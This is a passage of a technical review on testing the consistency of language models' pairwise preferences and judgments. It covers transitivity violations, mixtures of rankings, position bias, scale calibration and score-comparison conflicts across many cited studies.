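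This also explains why two studies seem to disagree about long lists. Li concludes that rankings become less reliable as items are added, while Pokharel and colleagues found that they become more stable. Li calculates the chance that an item's total is exactly right, which for the best of 100 texts means winning all 198 comparisons. With an error rate of 0.04, that chance is about 3 in 10,000. Pokharel and colleagues use Kendall's τ, which drops only slightly when a few items are slightly out of order, and each item in a longer list has more comparisons over which to average its errors.

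Changing the wording of a question can alter a ranking even when the answers to each wording are consistent. When Blumer and colleagues asked which of two numbers a model would "put first", the answers were almost free of contradictions, and the model overwhelmingly chose the smaller number, which comes first on the number line. Yet across all 50 wordings, the five models picked the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. A tester who used only one wording couldn't tell from the answers that another might reverse the order.

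For names, the feedback arc set contained 10% to 28% of the choices when the prompt used a single wording, apart from one wording that produced an almost alphabetical ranking. Taking the majority vote over all 50 wordings reduced this to 7%. These results come from an older dataset than the one used in the study's main experiments, with a different list of names.

Voting removes contradictions specific to one wording, but not a position bias shared across wordings. If 60% of the wordings favoured the first option in both orders, the majority would pick the first option both times, turning a moderate bias into a complete one. Each such pair adds one contradiction, so a feedback arc set of 7% means that the vote followed position for at most 14% of the pairs of names.

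### What balanced orders and repeated trials leave

Taking the majority answer over repeated trials at temperature 1 removes most random error if the errors are independent. A model that picks the wrong item 30% of the time will be wrong in a majority of 21 trials less than 3% of the time. Showing each pair equally often in both orders stops position bias from favouring one item. Together, these two methods would eliminate most of the crossings described so far.

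But balancing the order doesn't restore the information that a strong bias hides. Suppose a model slightly prefers the painting, enough for a 55% win rate without any bias. If it also picks the first of two equal items 98% of the time, the painting's win rate over both orders is only 50.4%. A tester would need nearly 4,000 trials to distinguish that from an even contest, compared with nearly 300 without the bias. The log-odds method from *BayesJudge* avoids this problem if the model's answer probabilities are available.

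Other biases depend on the items themselves, so reversing the order does not remove them. Yin and colleagues gave the same résumés different names and found that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of 128 trials. They could detect this preference only because they also swapped the names between the résumés. The equivalent for anchors is to describe the same item in several ways.

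Repeating one prompt also doesn't remove the effects of its wording. Some errors on distant pairs persist too. GPT-5.4 nano changed its answer depending on the order of the texts for 10% of the most distant readability pairs and 15% of the most distant essay pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* suggests that the judges treat some texts as close even though people rank them far apart. If so, better averaging would estimate the model's ranking more precisely but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to the human ranking.

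## Violations that noise does not explain: several rankings in one model

Some violations remain even after a tester repeats every comparison many times and shows each pair equally often in both orders. One possible reason is that the model has no single ranking. It may judge a loss by its price in some answers and by the grief it causes in others. The pooled answers can then form a cycle even though each answer follows a sensible order.

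### What one score per item implies

Suppose x beats y 70% of the time and y beats z 80% of the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) sets out three conditions on how often x should then beat z:

| Stochastic transitivity | General rule | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least half the time | At least 50% |
| Moderate | More often than the smaller of the two win rates, unless all three are equal | More than 70% |
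| Strong | At least as often as the larger of the two | At least 80% |

If each item has one score and the noise has the same distribution for every item, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the strong form must hold. A win rate then depends only on the gap between two scores and rises with it. The gap between x and z is at least as large as the gap between x and y or between y and z, so x must beat z at least as often as x beats y or y beats z.

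Independent noise is not enough if its distribution varies between items. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of four dice:

- A has 4 on four faces and 0 on two.
- B has 3 on every face.
- C has 6 on two faces and 2 on four.
- D has 5 on three faces and 1 on three.

The Thurstone model that Mazeika's team fitted has normal noise, so it cannot produce cycles such as one where A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each two-thirds of the time. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) shows that models of this kind always satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity.

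Violations of the strong form are crossings. If x beats z less often than it beats y, then x does better against y than against the lower item z. If x beats z less often than y does, then z does better against x than against the lower item y. Conversely, any crossing of anchors whose order the model accepts violates the strong form, even if it contains no cycle.

### Testing for any single ranking

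In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested whether noise around one ranking could explain the answers of seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each of their four tasks had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triads. The test has three steps:

1. Sort each triad by the items' average win rates. Measure how far the top item's win rate against the bottom one falls short of the larger of the other two win rates, and average this shortfall over all triads.
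2. Use isotonic regression to fit the win rates as a rising function of the gap between the items' average win rates. The function can have any shape, so the test does not assume a Bradley–Terry curve.
3. Simulate 1,000 data sets from the fitted curve and count how often chance produces a shortfall as large as the real one.

The shortfall was larger than chance would explain in nearly all combinations of model and task. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of prompt and presentation order, and every result was significant at the 5% level. The typical excess over chance ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092, or about nine percentage points per triad, for OLMo 3 7B on the question of whom a self-driving car should sacrifice.

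For example, in the self-driving car task, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If the executive is the higher anchor and the old woman the lower, the athlete is chosen over the higher anchor but not over the lower one, which is a strong crossing.

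The results are good evidence against a single ranking with identically distributed noise, but the tests do not rule out position bias and differences between prompts at the same time. In half of the fixed-order conditions, the item with the lower number in the researchers' list always came first, and in the other half it always came second. Within each condition, most items therefore came first against some opponents and second against others, so a constant position bias can create crossings. The pooled test avoids this by averaging over both orders, but it mixes four prompts. A test that used one prompt and averaged over both orders would rule out both explanations.

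The shortfall also misses some cycles. In the painting example, the order by average win rate is dog, painting, houseplant. The dog beats the houseplant 95% of the time and the painting 35% of the time, and the painting beats the houseplant 45% of the time. The 95% exceeds both other rates, so this triad has no shortfall even though it is a cycle.

### A mixture of rankings

*Transitivity of preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, shows how consistent choices can form a cycle when combined. A student repeatedly offers an adviser two of three meeting places, A, B and C, and the adviser picks the nearer one. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days. From nearest to farthest, the places rank ABC on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the last. Over many meetings, the adviser picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's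 paradox from voting theory, in which majority votes form a cycle although every voter has a consistent ranking.

Chawla and colleagues propose that language models behave as if they, too, switched between rankings. They suggest that this reflects training on text by millions of people with incompatible values. Their mixture Bradley–Terry model describes each answer in three steps:

1. Pick one of up to five rankings at random, with fixed weights.
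2. With some probability, ignore the ranking and toss a fair coin.
3. Otherwise, choose by the Bradley–Terry model, using the scores that belong to that ranking.

The resulting win rate is

P(i beats j) = Σ_k π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(s_ik − s_jk))) ]

where π_k is the weight of ranking k, α_k is the chance of a coin toss and s_ik is item i's score in that ranking.

The fit also estimates how many rankings it takes to explain the answers. This effective number is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five rankings share it equally. Human answers to the self-driving car dilemmas, which came from many people, had weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.57. The largest group of answers favored protecting children and pregnant women, and the next largest favored protecting doctors and executives.

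| Model | Self-driving car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

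\* The fitting procedure did not converge well.

The values near 5 are hard to interpret because the fit allows no more than five rankings. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five. DeepSeek's 4.89 therefore means that its answers are hard to summarise, but it is weak evidence for five distinct moral outlooks.

A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values, since they also appear in questions of fact. DeepSeek's largest component placed Denver 41st of the 50 cities by population, while two other components, with a combined weight of 41%, placed it third. There is only one correct order, so the likely cause is unstable knowledge about Denver.

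Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to four-fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted them as well as or better than a single ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the self-driving car. This supports the mixture but doesn't establish that the rankings exist separately in the model. The researchers acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent check on the components.

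The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. The effective number of rankings was 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, yet all eight had more violations than chance allows, with a typical excess between 0.011 and 0.077. One ranking with Bradley–Terry noise and coin tosses satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it cannot produce this excess. The largest of these excesses was OLMo's on half-lives. If OLMo knows little about half-lives and often answers by position, position bias in the fixed-order conditions could account for much of it. The fit also favours a small number of rankings and may have missed minor ones. Some answers may also not follow any ranking.

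### How large a crossing a mixture can produce

Suppose every answer follows some complete ranking, drawn at random in the same way whichever pair the tester shows. Consider any ranking that places the painting (x) above the dog (H). If the houseplant (M) is below the painting, the painting beats the houseplant. If the houseplant is above the painting, it is also above the dog, so the houseplant beats the dog. One of these must be true whenever the painting beats the dog, and therefore

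P(x beats H) ≤ P(x beats M) + P(M beats H)

This is the triangle inequality of choice theory, which Regenwetter and colleagues trace to Marschak in 1960 and others. They illustrate it with a second adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If that adviser also chooses by distance, the adviser must pick A over C at least 80% of the time, wherever the classes are.

For anchors, the inequality means that a mixture of rankings cannot produce a crossing larger than the rate at which the model inverts the anchors. In the painting example, the painting beats the dog 65% of the time but beats the houseplant only 45% of the time, a crossing of 20 points. The houseplant beats the dog only 5% of the time, so a mixture could produce a crossing of at most 5 points. If these win rates are accurate, no mixture of rankings fits them.

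With 20 trials per pair, the excess of 0.15 has a standard error of about 0.16, so chance could easily explain it. With 200 trials per pair and the same rates, the standard error would be 0.05 and z would be 2.9. Chance would produce an excess that large about once in 600 experiments. Those trials would not establish the cycle, because the painting's loss to the houseplant would still be uncertain. A tester can therefore rule out a mixture before knowing whether there is a cycle.

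The two tests can disagree in either direction. A cycle in which each item wins 60% of the time fits a mixture of rankings, as do the adviser's choices at 67%. But suppose the painting beats the houseplant 60% of the time and the dog 75% of the time, while the dog beats the houseplant 88% of the time. These rates contain no cycle, but no mixture fits them, because the crossing of 15 points (75% minus 60%) is larger than the 12% of comparisons in which the model picks the houseplant over the dog.

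Adding noise doesn't relax the limit. Bradley–Terry noise is equivalent to adding a random quantity to each item's score and sorting by the results, so each answer follows a newly drawn complete ranking. Answering by coin toss is equivalent to following a randomly ordered ranking. The limit therefore applies to the mixture Bradley–Terry model too. It also holds for answers pooled over prompts, if each prompt's answers satisfy it and the tester uses the prompts in the same proportions for every pair.

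In the value-ladder experiments by Ajayi and colleagues, models preferred the better of two tiers 97.3% of the time on average. A mixture of rankings could therefore produce dips of only about three percentage points between typical tiers, though larger ones between tiers that a model often confuses. The observed dips cannot be compared directly with this limit, because the experiments ran at temperature 0.

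### Comparisons that depend on the pair

If the win rates are accurate and break the triangle inequality, the model must compare different pairs in different ways. It might prefer the painting to the dog because the painting is worth more money, the dog to the houseplant because the dog can suffer, and the houseplant to the painting because the houseplant is alive. No single ranking is consistent with all three preferences.

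A model could produce such a cycle even if it considered the same features every time. Suppose three features rank the items as follows:

- painting, dog, houseplant
- dog, houseplant, painting
- houseplant, painting, dog

If the model picks one feature at random for each answer, the result is a mixture, and the painting beats the dog 67% of the time. If it chooses the item that wins on at least two features, the painting always beats the dog, the dog always beats the houseplant, and the houseplant always beats the painting. Makhijani and Ugander base a model on this kind of majority vote and show that three features are enough to represent any set of win rates among three items.

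Tversky proposed a rule of this type for gambles in 1969. For example, the gambles might be a 7/24 chance of $5.00, an 8/24 chance of $4.75, and so on up to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. A person might ignore small differences in probability and choose the larger prize, but choose the better chance when the difference is large. That person would prefer each gamble to the next one in the list, but the last to the first.

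In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 20 open-weight models gambles of this kind. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model and averaged it over both presentation orders. Of 6,000 triads, 222 formed a cycle in the direction that Tversky's rule predicts and 108 formed the opposite cycle. Cycles between near-equal options would probably split more evenly, so the difference suggests that some models change their basis of comparison. But one model, Qwen 3 30B, produced 54 of the 222. The six question formats also repeated the same gambles, so the triads are not independent evidence.

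Most of the choices also fit a mixture of rankings. Of each model's 30 combinations of gambles and format, an average of 25 to 28 fitted, depending on the temperature. More fitted at higher temperatures, which Song and colleagues attribute to win rates moving towards 50%, where the triangle inequality is easy to satisfy. For Gemma 3 27B, however, only five or six fitted. Neither sampling error nor a constant position bias can explain its failures, because the probabilities were exact and averaged over both orders, so it is the clearest case here of choices that no mixture can describe.

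The mixture also assumes that one answer does not affect the next, so testers should start a new conversation for every comparison. When Song and colleagues included a model's last ten choices in the prompt, the average number of combinations that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7 across 12 models.

Newer models also differ in how far their choices depart from a mixture of rankings. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026), GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose from 8,807 menus, each with two or more watches from a set of 18. GPT-6 Luna's choices were further from the nearest mixture than DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

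Researchers disagree about whether people compare options in this pair-dependent way. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's experiment and find that a model that compares gambles feature by feature fits most individuals' choices very well, including many that violate weak stochastic transitivity. By contrast, Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 data sets from groups of participants and found only four that departed significantly from a mixture of rankings, about as many as chance would produce.

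### Moral values and pooled answers

*Do large language models rank moral values?*, by Wasson, Song and colleagues, applies both kinds of test to moral judgements. Five models, with reasoning switched off, read pairs of one-sentence scenarios, such as a student copying a classmate's answers and a boy throwing rocks at cows, and chose the morally worse one. Each scenario violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The researchers used six sets of scenarios that differed in severity and tested the two presentation orders separately, which gave 12 sets of choices per model.

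Wasson and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the first token of its answer. These probabilities contain no sampling error, so a violation cannot be due to chance, but even a tiny violation counts as a failure. They tested the probabilities against the lenient (50%) and strict (90%) versions of a single fixed order. To test the mixture, they checked whether any weighting of all 5,040 possible rankings reproduced the probabilities. With more than five items, satisfying the triangle inequality for every triad does not guarantee that a mixture fits.

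| Model | One order, at least 50% | One order, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a single order only 0.24% of the time, so 36 of 60 is far more than chance would produce. But only GPT-5.2 often followed an order decisively, and a mixture fitted fewer choice sets than the lenient single order did.

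Position bias makes the 47 failures weaker evidence against a mixture than they seem. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one of them, Grok's ranking almost reversed, and physical care fell from first place to sixth. A constant bias can make a choice set fail the mixture test when the model sees each pair in only one order. In the earlier example of position bias, the painting beat the dog 60% of the time and the houseplant 40%. If the model sees the dog before the houseplant, the houseplant wins only 10% of the time. This fails the test because 60% is more than 40% plus 10%.

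When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 choice sets, every model except Llama satisfied both the lenient single order and the mixture. All four ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad. The researchers call this an aggregation artefact and report that the pooled order matched none of the individual choice sets. Their detailed results confirm this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's pooled order matches its order in two choice sets, the two presentations of the fourth severity level.

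The mathematics supports their warning. Pooling can create a fit to the mixture because averaging moves win rates towards 50%, and three win rates between one-third and two-thirds always satisfy the triangle inequality. Gemini's win rates fitted a mixture in none of its 12 choice sets, but they did after pooling. Pooling can never remove a fit, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture.

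However, the pooled order probably reflects a real tendency to judge more severe acts as worse, which position bias and the details of single scenarios had obscured before averaging. People had rated the severity of each scenario, and averaging their ratings by principle gives the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The pooled order for GPT-5.2 and Gemini is the same except that liberty and emotional care are swapped. This does not show that a model applies the order in any particular choice.

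Pooling can also create a strong crossing that no single prompt produces. Suppose one prompt produces the ranking "painting, dog, houseplant" and another produces "dog, houseplant, painting":

| Pair | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting over dog | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Dog over houseplant | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Painting over houseplant | 90% | 0% | 45% |

On average, the painting beats the dog and loses to the houseplant. Neither prompt produces this result on its own. Prompt 2 produces only a weak crossing, since the painting beats the dog 20% of the time and never beats the houseplant. A tester should therefore average over the two presentation orders within each prompt and check for crossings before combining the prompts. In this example, the separate results would show two rankings and a weak crossing, rather than the cycle suggested by the average.

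## Calibration: errors in the scale and errors in the order

"Calibration" has two meanings, and a scale can be badly wrong in either sense without putting any two items in the wrong order. A tester who sees an item in the wrong place may still conclude that the model is badly calibrated.

### Two meanings of calibration

In the first meaning of calibration, a judge that reports 80% confidence in each of a hundred comparisons is well calibrated if about 80 of its choices are correct. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested four models on which of two passages better answers a search query, and the models' confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong. This confidence can't help a tester find the errors, but it doesn't change the ranking, which depends only on the choices.

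The second meaning, scale calibration, is that the sizes of a model's scores, or of the gaps between them, match the quantities they should measure. If a model values one flight at $400 and another at $500, it should still value the second at $100 more when the tester asks in a different way.

The two meanings are connected when scores come from win rates. If a model picks the painting over the houseplant 73% of the time, their scores differ by one Bradley–Terry point. If further training makes the model more decisive and doubles all its log-odds, the win rate rises to 88% and the gap to two points. Every other gap doubles too, and the order stays the same.

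### Why a distorted scale keeps its order

Suppose a model replaces each item's correct score s with f(s), where f is an increasing function, meaning that a higher s always gives a higher f(s). The win rates become

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(s_i) − f(s_j))))

This is above one half exactly when s_i is greater than s_j, so the distortion cannot invert two anchors. It also cannot cause a crossing, because the dog's distorted score is still higher than the houseplant's. Any third item therefore still does worse against the dog than against the houseplant.

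For example, the function f(s) = exp(s) stretches the top of the scale and squeezes the bottom. It turns the scores of the rock (−2), houseplant (0), painting (1) and dog (2) into 0.14, 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The painting's win rates against the three anchors change from 95%, 73% and 27% to 93%, 85% and 1%, but they still fall as the anchors' scores rise.

Compressing the scale brings the anchors closer together, which makes accidental crossings more common. More trials remove these crossings because the underlying order is intact.

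### When one type of item is offset

A distortion can change the order if it affects some types of item and not others. Suppose a model scores every abstract concept 1.5 points too low when asked which of two things would be the greater loss, but scores physical things correctly. In this invented example, each concept should be one point above an anchor:

| Concept | Correct score | Score with offset | Anchor just below it | Correct win rate | Win rate with offset |
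|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A local tradition | −1 | −2.5 | Rock (−2) | 73% | 38% |
| A friendship | 1 | −0.5 | Houseplant (0) | 73% | 38% |
| A language | 3 | 1.5 | Dog (2) | 73% | 38% |

The correct order is language, dog, friendship, houseplant, tradition, rock. The model's order is dog, language, houseplant, friendship, rock, tradition. Each concept has dropped below an anchor, and tradition has fallen below the rock, which is the baseline. Yet there are no cycles or crossings, and a Bradley–Terry model with the shifted scores fits the win rates perfectly. The concepts also remain in the right order among themselves.

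A concept and a physical object with the same correct score receive different offsets, so the offset is not an increasing function of the correct score. It reverses a pair only when the concept should be ahead by less than 1.5 points, so the language, for instance, still ranks above the houseplant.

Educational testers face a similar problem, called differential item functioning, when pupils of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. For example, an arithmetic question about cricket scores may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game. The effect is uniform if the same group is at a disadvantage at every level of ability, and non-uniform if the disadvantage depends on ability. In a pairwise ranking, the concept and the physical object correspond to two pupils of equal ability, the anchor corresponds to the question, and a constant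 offset corresponds to a uniform effect.

The comparison also explains why the offset is hard to detect. Testers often use total scores to find pupils of equal ability. If every question puts one group at the same disadvantage, that group's totals fall too, and the analysis misses the disadvantage. In the example, the offset affects every comparison between a concept and an anchor, so the tester can't detect it from the model's own scores and needs an outside standard. Even then, a difference doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because the tester may have undervalued the rock.

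In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer a ten-question survey about how hateful 5,990 social media comments were. They fixed the comments' scores using earlier human ratings as the outside standard, and estimated how readily each model flagged hatefulness in general. They then estimated a separate adjustment for each model on comments aimed at each of 14 groups. Of the 126 adjustments, 82 were statistically significant, whereas chance would produce about 13 even at a lenient 10% threshold.

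All nine models rated comments aimed at Muslims as more hateful than the human scores predicted, and they generally rated comments aimed at gay people as less hateful. Two comments that people consider equally hateful could therefore be far apart in a model's ranking. The human ratings may contain offsets of their own, so the result shows that models and people differ but not which is right.

### Right order, wrong scale, and the reverse

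Essay marking gives a clear example of a general offset. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models mark the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B's marks averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below them. Despite this 219-point spread, every model's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant offset doesn't affect correlation.

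Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human marks to estimate each model's average offset and subtracted that offset from the model's other marks. The typical error fell from 191 points to 160. Most of the error therefore came from disagreement about individual essays, including noise in the human marks, and subtracting a constant cannot remove that disagreement.

A general offset does not change the order of an essay and an anchor essay marked by the same model, because both marks shift together, but it does move essays past a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, the severe judge Nova Lite failed essays that human markers had passed, and these made up 56% of all the essays. Mixing model versions can also make a general offset affect only some essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, so if a tester used both, the essays marked by the newer version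 would drop past the others.

A model can also have a fairly accurate scale but no useful order. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models give marks out of 100 to 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays. The models marked with no guidance, with the human markers' guidance, and with that guidance plus five example scripts and their marks. In the table, the averages and standard deviations pool the five models' marks, while the errors and correlations compare the mean of the five models with the mean of five human markers.

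| Marking | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 (between two markers) | 0.05 (between two markers) |
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Models, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Models, guidance and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The examples brought the models' average to within 2.3 marks of the human average and cut the error by three-quarters, but the rank correlation stayed near zero. A small error is easy to achieve here. Judging by the spread of the human marks, a marker who gave every script 66 would also be only two or three marks off on average.

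The near-zero correlation is weak evidence against the models, however, because the human markers hardly agreed with each other either, so even the average of five markers is mostly noise. Scores from a marker who knew the true quality of every essay would correlate with that average at only about 0.4, and this estimate is very uncertain. With 55 essays, the 95% confidence interval for the models' correlation runs from −0.22 to 0.28. The study shows that examples can correct a scale without improving the order, but not how well the models would order essays whose quality people agreed on.

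The models' marks also contained an offset against AI-written essays. Human markers gave essays written by people and by AI almost the same average, 66.2 and 66.4, but the models gave the AI-written essays lower marks in nearly all conditions.

On physics questions with definite answers, Yeadon and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They gave the models deliberately wrong solutions to 1,151 questions, which distorted the scale of the marks much more than their order. The average error rose from 13% of the available marks to 32%, but the rank correlation with human marks fell only from 0.85 to 0.77.

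### Scores that bunch at a few values

When a model gives numerical scores directly, it often uses only a few of the available numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, for example, it often chooses multiples of 5 or 10. Licht and colleagues suggest this happens because some numbers are more common in training text. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent".

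Bunched scores can rank items well but misstate the distances between them. Llama-3.3-70B's scores for the negativity of campaign advertisements had a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores derived from human comparisons, close to Qwen-2.5-72B's 0.91. But Llama's typical error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29, more than twice Qwen's 0.13. These scores were weighted by probability, but the weighting hardly helped Llama because the model put nearly all the probability on a single number. Its overconfidence, a calibration error in the first sense, thus caused a calibration error in the second sense.

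Rounding cannot put a better item below a worse one, but it can give them the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received identical scores. When GPT-5 compared answers directly, it almost always picked one, even though it could declare a tie. Its choices recovered differences in quality that the scores had hidden.

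A more capable judge may also bunch its scores more. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compared two judges, Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite. Flash gave 274 descriptions a score of 0 and 731 a score of 9, so half the pairs tied. When it ranked the descriptions directly, only 2.7% of pairs tied. Flash was more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking but less accurate at scoring.

Sometimes equal scores are right and the comparison is misleading. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the average gap between two answers' scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models still picked winners in direct comparisons, but for many questions with almost no score gap, the winner changed when the comparison was repeated. To check whether a tie is real, a tester can repeat the comparison in both orders. The scores probably missed a difference if the same item keeps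 winning, while a tie is more plausible if the winner keeps changing.

### When scores and direct comparisons disagree

Wang and colleagues measured how often scores conflict with direct comparisons, a problem they call score-comparison inconsistency. The clearest case is a response that receives the lower score but wins the direct comparison. Their conflict ratio also counts pairs with equal scores where one response wins, and pairs with different scores where the comparison is a tie.

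The TrustJudge paper tests several judges on 10,800 pairs of responses, first with ordinary scores from 1 to 5. Its method instead asks the judge for a score out of 100 and averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it.

| Judge | Conflict ratio, 1–5 scores | Conflict ratio, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
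| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

For Llama-3.1-70B, weighting by probability lowered the ratio to 17.1%, a 100-point scale lowered it to 17.9%, and the full method lowered it to 14.9%. The gains depended on the task. In a separate test with three smaller judges, the average ratio fell from 23.3% to 20.6%, but it didn't fall on mathematics questions.

Many of these conflicts may be ties rather than reversals. A judge that orders responses perfectly but rounds its scores to five equally common values would give equal scores to a fifth of random pairs. If direct comparison produces a winner in all of those pairs, the conflict ratio is 20%, even though no lower-scored response wins. This is close to Llama-3.1-70B's 23.3%, and such ties explain why finer scores reduce the ratio.

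At the other extreme, if the scores were unrelated to the comparisons, the ratio would be about 60%, which is the same 20% from equal scores plus half of the remaining 80%. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 reached 58.8%, about twice the original model's ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. Heavy bunching could also produce such a high ratio by increasing the number of equal scores.

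A conflict between the two methods is not a cycle. The scores always form a consistent order, and the comparisons may form another.

### Testing score gaps with prices

Most scales in this field have no natural unit, so it is hard to say whether a gap is the right size. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, avoided this problem by using dollars. Their prompts describe a person's priorities, such as keeping a fare low, and ask two kinds of question about flights, apartments or hotels:

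- What is the most this person would pay for the item?
- Given two items with listed prices, how much would the second price have to change for the person to be indifferent between the offers?

Suppose a model answers that the person would pay $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and $500 for flight B, which costs $350. A is then worth $100 more than it costs, and B $150 more. The price of B could rise by $50 before the person stopped preferring it, so the answer to the second question should be $50. In general, for items x and y with values U and listed prices p and q, the answer should be

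[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and made 48 such checks per model. The table shows how often the two methods gave significantly different amounts, and how often they significantly favoured opposite offers. The last three columns give the typical error left after fitting the best single set of dollar values to all of a model's answers, also as a percentage of the average price.

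| Model | Amounts differ | Opposite offers | Flights | Apartments (monthly) | Hotels (nightly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
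| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

Errors in size were far more common than errors in order. Across the six models, the amounts differed in 211 of 288 checks, but the preferred offer changed in only 19. However, the test for a change in the preferred offer is also stricter, because both answers have to differ clearly from zero. Qwen had the fewest significant differences but some of the largest errors, probably because its answers varied more from one call to the next.

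Some of the reversals could come from a distortion that keeps the items in order. Suppose the correct values of two apartments are $1,000 and $2,000, and their rents are $800 and $1,600. The second is the better offer, with a surplus of $400 against $200. If a model halves both values, the apartments stay in the same order, but the surpluses become −$300 and −$600, so the first offer looks better. An increasing distortion preserves the order of the values but can change the order of the offers, because the tester subtracts a price from each distorted value.

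Direct comparisons can also give inconsistent sizes. If A is worth $10 more than B, and B $10 more than C, then A should be worth $20 more than C. An answer of $5 keeps the order transitive but gets the size wrong. Ford and colleagues compared direct answers with such sums 96 times per model. The share of checks with a significant difference ranged from 6% for Qwen to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8, but the preferred offer reversed in only 7 of the 576 checks.

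Splitting a change into smaller steps made the sums less accurate. In an extra test with only four sequences of offers, GPT-OSS's sums differed from its direct answers by 8% of the price with two steps and by 36% with sixteen. A preference for round numbers might contribute, because small rounding errors can add up over many steps.

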